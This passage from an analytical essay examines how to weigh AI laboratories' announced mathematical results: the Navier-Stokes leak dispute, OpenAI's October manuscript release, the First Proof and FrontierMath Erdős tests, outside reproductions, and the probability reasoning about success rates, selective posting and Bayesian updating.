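Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI turned to the versions with a force, which most researchers had ignored, only after hearing about the pair's work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) also reports him saying he was not accusing anyone.

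OpenAI denies the allegations. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company concedes that its models may have benefited from anonymised records of the pair's sessions, but considers this unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

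The similarity of the methods is weak evidence of a leak. Laín-Sanclemente lists OpenAI's two manuscripts alongside the work of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa, Alpöge and Buckmaster as examples of one approach. But papers using that approach had been public since 2023, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Versions C and D are also part of the official problem, so a team working through all four versions would have tried them without a leak. OpenAI's best evidence against a leak is its Euler theorem, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had released no force-free proof that its agents could have copied.

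The question about training is harder to settle. The pair had their breakthrough about two weeks before the new model's training began, so the dates do not rule out that their work influenced it. OpenAI says it offered to show them all its prompts, which would reveal any hints from the staff but not what was in the training data.

Even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point, its researchers had a hint. They believed a rumour that someone had just solved two of these problems, which made a very expensive attempt look worthwhile. The rumour was false, since the pair had solved no Millennium problem at the time. After the unit distance proof, Hoel had suggested that a false claim that a solution exists could work almost as well as a true one. The rumour appears to have had that effect on OpenAI's staff, though it is unclear whether they passed it on to the agents. According to The Pioneer,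 Noam Brown told reporters, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

### The release of 6 October

One of the main complaints about OpenAI's earlier claims was that it had not said how many problems its models had tried. Its next release, on 6 October, answered that complaint and contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to thezvi, one model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proofs, leaving 719.

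Business Standard reports that OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and Lean versions of many proofs. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel it had set up in September. The panel had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to name the model, the prompts and the computing used, and not to turn mathematical results into marketing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI left out the prompts and the computing for each problem. One line of the prompt is public. thezvi quotes OpenAI telling the model that even if a problem was open, "you should resolve it and present a full solution".

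The model's estimated success rate on the 4,000 problems tried is 9.3% if each of the 372 families answers one problem, or 18% if each of the 722 manuscripts answers a separate one. The share of complete solutions is lower because some manuscripts report only progress on a problem.

The three-hour average covers only successful results, just as the $50 figure from Anthropic's OpenBSD search covers only the one successful run. If failed attempts took as long on average, the model used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The true figure could be higher, since a model may work longer on a problem it cannot solve.

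If OpenAI published the full list of 4,000 problems, outsiders could use it to compare a public model fairly with OpenAI's. A model with a 9.3% success rate would fail on all of 50 randomly chosen problems less than 1% of the time, so a score of zero would be good evidence that the public model is weaker. Testing the public model only on the solved problems would be unfair, because those are by definition the ones OpenAI's model got right. It would also leave out the other 3,600, some of which the public model might solve.

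The number of problems does not give the success rate per attempt, because the model may have tried some problems several times. It also doesn't show how often the model produced a false proof. A prompt that demands a full solution probably encourages false proofs, and neither Engadget nor Business Standard reports how many of them OpenAI discarded. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the manuscripts, reflect only errors that remained after OpenAI's own selection.

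### One prompt and one agent

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in the same magazine. He said readers should treat claims about "one-shotting problems with a single agent" as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

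Sutherland's objection concerns attribution, not the theorems. Attribution matters because a model that can solve a famous problem from one prompt in three hours is far more useful than one that needs 10,000 agents and a team of specialists. OpenAI has responded with documents rather than access to the model. Its reasoning summaries and computing estimates make the claim more plausible, but the company prepared them itself, and a summary can omit failed runs and help from staff. Outsiders also don't have the prompts, so they cannot check them for mathematical hints as they could with the unit distance proof.

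There were also exceptions. Thezvi names one, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and perhaps the most surprising result in the release. Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. The most impressive account of the method should therefore not be applied to this theorem.

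Releasing the model later would only partly meet Sutherland's demand. The released version could differ from the one that wrote the manuscripts, as happened with o3, and its training data could include the published proofs. The best test of the single-prompt claim would use either the original version or new problems chosen in advance.

### The cycle double cover proof

An earlier OpenAI result could have been tested in the way Sutherland asks for. In July 2026 the company announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture and credited it to GPT-5.6 Sol, timing the announcement to the model's full public release.

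The conjecture says that one can choose loops in a graph, a network of points joined by lines, so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces work because each edge borders two faces. The conjecture excludes graphs in which a single line is the only connection between two parts. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that eight loops are always enough, which cannot be literally true because a point where nine lines meet needs at least nine simple loops. Each of the eight "loops" must be allowed to cross itself or consist of several separate loops. Leaving this out is harmless in a magazine, but it would change the theorem in a formal statement.

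OpenAI published the prompt, in which it told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to work for "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up. Sutherland said that most of the prompt was there to make the model try hard enough. If all 64 agents worked for eight hours, the run took 512 agent-hours, which is expensive for an individual, but a university department could afford it.

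Since the prompt and the model were public, outsiders could have re-run the experiment in the strict sense, but no one appears to have published such a run. One successful run without web access would have confirmed that customers could get the result, and ten runs would have given a rough success rate. The test will remain possible as long as OpenAI offers the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cannot have learned the proof in training.

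The proof was short and combined known methods. Noga Alon found its shortness surprising for such a well-known conjecture. Sutherland suggests that a problem's reputation for being hard can keep people from working on it, so some supposedly hard problems have easy solutions. If so, public models should be able to solve some of the problems in the October release as well.

### Public models and the October results

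There is little direct evidence that outsiders can reproduce these results with public models. Thezvi quotes a user called Sauers, who says that agents running Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol solved some of the problems before OpenAI's release and that the solutions are on GitHub. Nobody appears to have verified this. If it is true, it is better evidence against novelty than Ma's session on the unit distance problem, because the agents could not have known that OpenAI had a solution. To confirm it, someone would need to match the solutions to OpenAI's theorems, check the proofs and show that the files date from before 6 October.

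No other reproduction of the October results or of the Navier–Stokes proof with a public model seems to have appeared by late November. Mimi Dai used publicly available ChatGPT to understand OpenAI's Euler construction and to help with some calculations. In *Finite-time blowup for 2D unforced IPM* (2026), she proves a similar breakdown for the porous-medium equations without a force. She worked from OpenAI's proof, so her paper extends the result rather than reproducing it. It suggests that a public model can help a specialist follow and adapt such a construction, as GPT-5.5 Pro did for the forum contributors who improved the unit distance exponent.

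The lack of reproductions is weak evidence that the October results were beyond public models. People rarely publish failed attempts, and since 6 October anyone attempting a reproduction has had to keep the model away from hundreds of published solutions.

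## First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős: problems and budgets fixed in advance

After a laboratory publishes a proof, anyone who tries to reproduce the result with a public model knows that an answer exists and may leak it to the model. Two projects avoid this by choosing problems that have no public solution. First Proof uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept private, and FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that nobody had solved.

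### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The organisers posted the proofs in encrypted form and released readable versions on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try any AI system on the questions. Every entrant had the same hint, that a short proof existed.

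On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave the questions to two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which forbade web searches, and the contributor of each question commented on the best answer to it. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems and that only two held up. Those were the answers to Problems 9 and 10. The contributors' comments are slightly more favourable to the models. On Problem 6, ChatGPT replied that it could not answer, and only Gemini offered a proof. On Problem 8, the mistakes could be repaired with a lot of extra calculation.

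### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training, and published its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six (Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, the company at first believed its answer to Problem 2 but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left five it considered probably correct, with several others still under review. The Sociable reverses this order and reports that the count rose from five to six.

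The organisers did not grade the first batch and left correctness to an informal online discussion, so the count of five is OpenAI's own, based on feedback from experts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

OpenAI also admitted to substantial human help. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Pachocki conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

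Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* argues that this help was strictly against the rules, which did not allow people to contribute mathematical ideas. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how people worked. Either way, the help makes it harder to credit the result to the model alone.

### Two correct answers against five

The table compares the two efforts on the six problems that OpenAI at some point counted as solved.

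| Problem | Best attempts by public models | OpenAI's view of its own attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reached the key step, then used a method that cannot work | Correct at first, wrong by 20 February |
| 4 | A plan that cannot succeed | Probably correct |
| 5 | Right statement, with gaps or errors in the proof | Probably correct |
| 6 | A vague argument from Gemini, none from ChatGPT | Probably correct |
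| 9 | Essentially correct | Probably correct |
| 10 | Correct, and more efficient than the contributor's own answer | Probably correct |

The withheld model leads on Problems 4, 5 and 6. The public models were partway to a solution of Problem 5, so the clearest evidence of greater ability comes from Problems 4 and 6. Three problems are also a very small sample. If two systems were equally good and exactly one of them solved each problem, a given system would solve all three one time in eight.

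Scientific American later wrote that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models. Those efforts differed from the public tests in more than the model used. The organisers had decided not to use conversation to get better answers from the public models, whereas OpenAI's staff worked with their internal model for a week.

According to OpenAI's account of that week, James Lee, one of its researchers, tried the model over the first weekend, and it solved Problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. It solved Problem 6 later and Problem 4 two days after that. Lee credits the continuing training, and he may be right, but during those days his colleagues were also retrying problems, suggesting strategies and selecting answers. Someone could have separated these causes by giving ChatGPT 5.2 Pro the same help for a week.

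### The second and third batches

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves and accepted only public models and scaffolds built on them. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system had one uninterrupted run of at most 24 hours on ten new problems. Thirty specialists then marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least one of the four systems gave an acceptable proof for seven of the problems.

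This design removes the doubts about human help, but it also rules out measuring a withheld model's lead. It does allow a fair assessment of scaffolds. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone cost $117 for the ten problems, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold from a team led from ETH Zurich that relied mainly on the same model, cost $3,186.

Results from the third batch followed on 14 October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly for $36, and that ProofCouncil, now using Astra, answered nine for $1,888. Both scores were two problems higher than in June. This is modest evidence of progress, because the problems were new and a slightly easier set could produce the same gain.

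The third batch included Humanize, a scaffold around the open-weight model Kimi K3. Its run cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers considered it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the public model of December 2025. Outsiders who want to repeat a mathematical result with a model that no company can withdraw therefore have to use a much weaker one. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027, with separate tests for open-weight and closed systems.

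### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős compares a withheld model with public ones under the same conditions, which First Proof's first batch did not do. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026. He included only conjectures for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

In the test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, each model gets a conjecture written in Lean and must prove or disprove it in Lean, so no human has to mark the answer. The model works in a fixed scaffold with mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. It has one attempt, which ends when the model has succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

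The test covered four public models (Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI) and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the public models solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions is about adding every pair in a set of n different whole numbers and counting the primes that divide at least one of the sums. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 give the sums 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the count is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log n. Astra proved that it is at least a constant times the square root of n.

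The other solution disproves a conjecture by Erdős and two colleagues about colouring the points of a network so that joined points differ in colour. They suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even when every finite part of it is extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the parts are close enough to needing two, three colours are always enough for the whole network.

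OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by discarding a third solution, which had cost $405. Astra's failures still count, since an attempt that fails with $550 would also have failed with $300. But the model was given the wrong balance as it worked, and might have used its budget differently with the right one.

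### What the extra attempts reveal

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. They do not count these toward the score. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
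| 74 | Colours for networks that almost need only two | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Possible growth rates for networks that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved none of another 56 conjectures, which had two to five completed attempts each and 172 attempts in total. Its 3% score is therefore an average over very different problems. It solves two of them almost every time, three sometimes, and nearly all the rest rarely or never at these prices.

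Failures count as evidence here because readers know what resources each model had. If someone reports only that GPT-5.6 Sol "couldn't solve" a problem, readers can't tell whether it had one short conversation or a thousand long runs. In this test, Sol failed with $300, 72 hours, a known scaffold and a library. It therefore probably wouldn't usually solve the problem under those conditions, but the result doesn't show what it could do with $3,000. A single failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since Astra missed Problems 548 and 571 in the benchmark run and solved them later.

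The budget also affects the comparison between models. Only three of Astra's six solutions to Problem 74, and none of its four to Problem 126, cost $150 or less. With half the budget, Astra might easily have scored zero like the other models, and the test would have shown no difference between them.

Two successes are weak evidence for ranking five models. If Astra and Sol were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would have both about one time in four. Even 68 failures are compatible with an average success rate of a few per cent.

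The repeated attempts make the case for Astra much stronger. Not counting the two benchmark runs that singled out Problems 74 and 126, Astra made eight attempts at them in total and succeeded every time, for less than $300 per attempt. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so on these two problems, at least, Astra could do something that the public models could not do at the same price. Erik Hoel called for this kind of control in The Intrinsic Perspective after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture.

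### Finding a solution or deriving one

A model can also "solve" a problem by finding someone else's solution. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that announcements often leave out "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of such reliance on earlier work. At one end, the model reproduces a full solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in ways that can amount to real research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls.

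An episode from October 2025 belongs at the first end. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems, and Weil deleted his post. The solutions were correct, and finding obscure papers is useful to mathematicians. But people took the post to mean that GPT-5 had worked out the answers itself, which was false. Anyone with GPT-5 and a search tool could have repeated the result, but that would only have confirmed that the papers existed.

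Several First Proof answers fall between the two ends. Tamara Kolda, who contributed Problem 10 of the first batch, found the main idea of the model's answer in an older paper that the model had not cited. For Problem 1, ChatGPT quoted a short sketch from the contributor's homepage and described it as a detailed proof. The organisers had kept the full proofs off the internet, but they could not remove every related idea.

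An even clearer example comes from the second batch, for which Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on a theorem he had recently published about paper Möbius bands. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof would solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. One followed it line by line in places and copied his labels without citing him. Recognising that the old proof would work in a new setting took some mathematical skill, but far less than inventing the proof.

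Open problems rule out the first end of the range, as long as they really are open, but they do not guarantee a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method.

### Failures that usually go unreported

Tao complains more broadly that companies and users announce their successes but not their failures. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record AI attempts at Erdős problems. Only 1 to 2% of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. A reader who had seen only the announced solutions would have guessed a much higher rate.

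A count of successes may need checking even when the number of attempts is public. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an AI system that tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection and resolved nine (2.5%), apparently the nine problems that Google announced in May. But the nine statements came from only seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants. The system had clearly solved four of the seven. Whether it solved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density", and the other two are still open.

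OpenAI's October release is better than most because the company said how many problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems on which it reported results. That is about 234 of the 4,000 it tried, or 6%. This rate is not comparable with Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, because the problems differ and OpenAI did not fix and publish a budget for each attempt beforehand. The paper also mentions a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without both lists of problems and both budgets, outsiders cannot tell whether the later problems were harder or the budget for each was smaller.

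### What success on other problems can show

Neither project repeats a laboratory's announced result. FrontierMath Erdős cannot include the unit distance conjecture, because it is no longer open. GPT-5.5's score of zero is still relevant to whether public models could have disproved the conjecture unaided, since Bloom was looking for open problems whose solutions might have a similar impact. The score suggests that GPT-5.5 rarely solves such problems without a hint. But Xiao Ma used the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, and one problem can be much easier for a model than 68 others of equal fame.

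The Lean requirement also makes the test harder, because a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before writing every step in Lean, especially if the argument needs theorems that Lean's library lacks. Sol needed three weeks to put OpenAI's unit distance proof into Lean, so a model that found the same proof during this test would almost certainly have failed. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. The format probably favours problems with elementary solutions and models with a lot of practice in Lean.

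The choice of problems can also favour some models. Seven of the FrontierMath Erdős problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of pairs are different, so a model with one good idea about them might solve several problems. For First Proof's second batch, the organisers tried candidate problems on several public models before choosing ten, and those models had failed on all ten. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which one of the four competing systems relied on, but not ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because they could not use it without OpenAI keeping the data. The Gemini system therefore faced only problems that its model had already failed, which was not true of the systems that relied on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

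A list of open problems also becomes less useful as people and AI systems solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October 2026. This doesn't affect the existing scores, because the tested models' training data predates all the solutions. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any problem solved before a later model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. The remaining problems will tend to be the hardest, and most models score zero on those, which makes it hard to see differences between models.

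## What the cases have in common, and how to weigh a partial reproduction

First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős set their conditions in advance, but anyone judging a new announcement usually has only a partial reproduction to rely on. Two more reproductions from 2026 belong with the earlier cases.

The first concerns the sum-product conjecture, which says that a large set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. If a number can be paired with itself, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums of two members and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for n numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to n². Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom and Will Sawin, disproved this for real numbers soon after OpenAI's unit distance proof, which had inspired them. Huang (2026), in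 *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, then gave the public model their theorem without the proof. He told the model that the theorem was recent and that mathematicians accepted it, and used three fixed prompts to request a plan, a proof and a critical review. Seven of eight runs produced a proof that Huang judged correct, and in the eighth the model reported a gap in its argument.

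The second comes from Google Research. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold in which many runs of a model propose strategies, look for faults in them and combine what is left. After OpenAI's announcement, they used this scaffold to give Gemini 3.1 Pro the unit distance problem, without internet access. Fifteen rounds of exploration led to a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. In describing the experiment, they don't say whether anyone checked the draft, how many runs there were, or whether the prompt revealed that the conjecture was false.

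| Case | Public model | Hints | Scaffold | Attempts disclosed | Part reached | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, Ma's session | GPT-5.5 Pro | A disproof exists; Ma chose the idea | None | No | A disproof, by Hoel's account | Nobody named |
| Unit distance, Google's scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | Many runs, combined | 15 rounds, number of runs unknown | The central construction | No check reported |
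| Sum-product conjecture | GPT-5.5 Pro | The theorem is true | Three fixed prompts | 7 of 8 succeeded | Full proof | The experimenter |
| Olympiad gold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two methods, later removed | Repeated checking | Successful runs only | 5 of 6 problems | The experimenters |
| FreeBSD flaw, AISLE | Eight small models | The function and facts about its input | None | One run per model, all succeeded | Recognition | AISLE |
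| FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, Vidoc | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | The file | File divided into parts | 9 of 12 succeeded | Search within a file | Vidoc |
| Coding scores of gpt-oss-20b | The same model | The published scores | Rebuilt from the model's behaviour | Number of harness versions unknown | Both scores, within 0.3 points | Automatic tests |
| October manuscripts | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | None, by one user's account | Agents | No | Some of the problems | Nobody |

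Nobody has reproduced the Navier–Stokes proof with a public model, so it has no row in the table. The sum-product case differs from the others because the original result came from people. Levent Alpöge later announced that an agent running Claude Mythos had proved the same theorem, but Huang notes that the agent's success rate and cost are not public.

Independent checking is rare in these cases. Automatic tests determined the coding scores, but the people who ran the experiments judged the other results themselves.

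### What each outcome implies

A reproduction bears differently on the correctness, attribution, novelty and difficulty of the original result.

A second proof adds the most confidence that a theorem is true when nobody has checked the first. If a mathematician accepts the outsider's proof, the theorem is true even if the laboratory's own proof has a mistake. Once a complete Lean proof exists, another proof adds almost no confidence. A partial success, such as a proof of a weaker theorem, supports only what it proves. A failure has no bearing on correctness, since models often fail to prove true theorems. Benchmark scores are different because there is no proof to inspect. If outsiders run the same model and cannot get its published score, as happened with Reflection 70B, they have reason to doubt either the score or their own harness.

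A public model's success is, if anything, weak evidence that the laboratory's model had no secret help, though some readers take it as a sign of the opposite. If GPT-5.5 Pro can disprove a conjecture after one sentence of help, it is easier to believe that a stronger model did so without that sentence. A partial success is weaker evidence of the same kind. A failure is hardly evidence either way, because the older public model may just be less capable.

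Reproductions are best at testing novelty, the claim that no earlier model could get the result. One verified success without hints or contamination refutes that claim. A success with hints refutes only the narrower claim that earlier models lacked the knowledge or technical skill. If the outsider reproduces only part of the result, the new model's advantage may lie in the rest. For instance, the models AISLE used recognised flaws, but the largest lead Anthropic reported was in writing exploits. The more serious the outsider's effort, the more a failure supports the claim of novelty.

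Difficulty is harder to judge because people use the word in several ways. If the public model succeeds with a hint, the work left after the hint was easy enough for that model. A partial success may show which steps were hard. Failure despite a good hint suggests that the result was hard even for a solver who knew where to look.

### Success rates and costs

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is the cost per attempt divided by p.

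If each attempt costs $10 and has a 2% chance of success, a success costs $500 on average. Someone who gives up after 5 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and a success becomes more likely than not at 35 attempts. Huang's runs used 132,400 reasoning tokens on average and succeeded 7 times out of 8, so by the same calculation each correct proof took about 151,300 tokens.

An expected cost can mislead when it combines several problems. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that GPT-6 Astra costs roughly $10,000 per solution, based on its budget of $300 per attempt and its score of 3%. This estimates the cost of trying one new conjecture after another until the model solves one, not the cost of solving a particular conjecture. Astra solved the problem about colouring networks in every attempt, at an average cost of $159, but a user could spend far more than $10,000 on some of the others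 without success.

Failures also limit how large p is likely to be. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that would happen only one time in twenty, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a hundred failures and no successes, the upper bound is about 3%.

The upper bound on the success rate is loose when there are few attempts. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. (The approximation 3/n would give 37.5%, which is too high because n is small.) After one failed attempt, the rate could still be as high as 95%.

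The bound is also much weaker for a single problem than for a group of problems. Astra failed in all 172 extra attempts on 56 of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, so its average success rate on that group is probably below 1.7%. But it made only about three attempts at each conjecture, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% for any one of them.

These calculations assume that conditions are the same for every attempt. An outsider who improves the prompt after every failure has made one attempt with each prompt, and the last prompt may have a much higher success rate than the first.

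### Selective posting

People rarely announce that a model has failed to solve a famous problem. Suppose 50 people each give a public model one attempt at a problem it solves 2% of the time, and they post only successes. The chance that at least one success appears is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A reader who doesn't know about the other attempts may conclude that the model solves the problem easily.

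The post is weak evidence of a high success rate, even though the success it reports is real. If 50 people try, at least one success is about 64% likely at a success rate of 0.02 and practically certain at 0.5, so a post is only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. If one person had announced a single attempt beforehand and then succeeded, that success would be 25 times as likely at the higher rate.

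The number of posts is more informative. Fifty attempts would produce about 25 successes on average if the success rate were 50%, and about one if it were 2%. A single reported success after a widely publicised announcement may therefore indicate a low success rate, although people also lose interest in repeating something once someone else has done it.

Laboratories select their results too. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". One way to get the denominator is to choose problems at random and report every outcome. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) did this with conjectures from recent mathematics papers, most of them posted since February 2026. They drew 200 papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and let OpenAI's models make up to three attempts at it. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried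 the conjectures Sol had left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained.

| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. About 84% of these passed a review by another instance of the same model, leaving roughly 105, or just over half of the sample. No expert checked them, so the share of correct answers could be considerably lower.

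Some of the answers also don't address what the question was meant to ask. One counterexample, to a conjecture in number theory, was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a network with a single point. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians meant to exclude such cases but forgot to say so. A new instance of the model that had proposed the counterexamples classified about 60% of those that survived review from the first two attempts as objects a specialist would routinely try.

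A public model proposed an answer to 41% of the conjectures in this sample on a first attempt, which typically cost about a dollar. A laboratory's report that its new model has resolved an open conjecture from a recent paper is therefore, on its own, little evidence of an advance. Resolving a conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades is better evidence.

### How far one result should change one's view

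Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let "real advance" mean that, without hints and at equal budgets, the withheld model solves problems of this kind several times as often as the best public model. Someone starts 70% confident that the new model is a real advance, then learns that a public model got the result with a hint. Suppose that this would happen with probability 0.5 if the advance is real and 0.9 if it is not. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

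Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the evidence in that case gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for a real advance and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for no advance. The new confidence in a real advance is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.27), or 56%.

| Result with the public model | Probability if the advance is real | Probability if it is not | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a hint | 0.5 | 0.9 | 56% |
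| Success without a hint, equal budget | 0.05 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Failure with a hint | 0.5 | 0.1 | 92% |
| Failure without a hint, equal budget | 0.95 | 0.4 | 85% |

If a public model reproduces the result with hints, confidence in the laboratory's claimed advance falls only moderately, because the public model could well do this even if the new model is much better. Success without hints on an equal budget is much stronger evidence against the claim, because it would be rare if the advance were real.

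With these numbers, a failure with a hint supports the laboratory more than a failure without one. A weaker model will often fail without help, but if it fails even after someone tells it what to prove, the gap between the models is probably larger.

Selective posting weakens all of this evidence, so knowing how many people tried can matter as much as knowing whether they had the hint. Suppose ten people each try once with the hint, and we learn only that at least one succeeded. That outcome has a probability of 99.9% if the advance is real and practically 100% if it is not, so confidence in the advance should stay at 70%. With ten unhinted attempts, the probabilities are about 40% and nearly 100%, and confidence falls to 48% instead of 16%.

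Readers who disagree with these numbers can substitute their own. The ratio between the two probabilities in each row determines how much a result should change someone's view, so a result that is equally likely either way should not change it at all.

### Three kinds of difficulty

People who call a result hard may mean that it is hard to find unaided, hard to find once someone has said where to look, or hard to check. These difficulties differ greatly for the OpenBSD flaw. Anthropic found it in a search of about a thousand runs, while a small model explained it when given the right function and a strong hint. Checking it means sending the right data to a machine and seeing whether it crashes.

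A hinted reproduction measures how hard a result is to find once the announcement has shown the solver where to look, not how hard it was to find unaided.

The hint can range from a single fact to most of the solution. Huang's prompt stated the theorem but no method, so the model had to find the number field approach on its own. In Ma's session, a person also chose among the model's ideas. Huang describes a third example, in which Boris Alexeev of OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Pro the unit distance proof and told it to disprove the sum-product conjecture in the same way. All three sessions produced a proof with the same public model, but Alexeev's left the model much less to discover.

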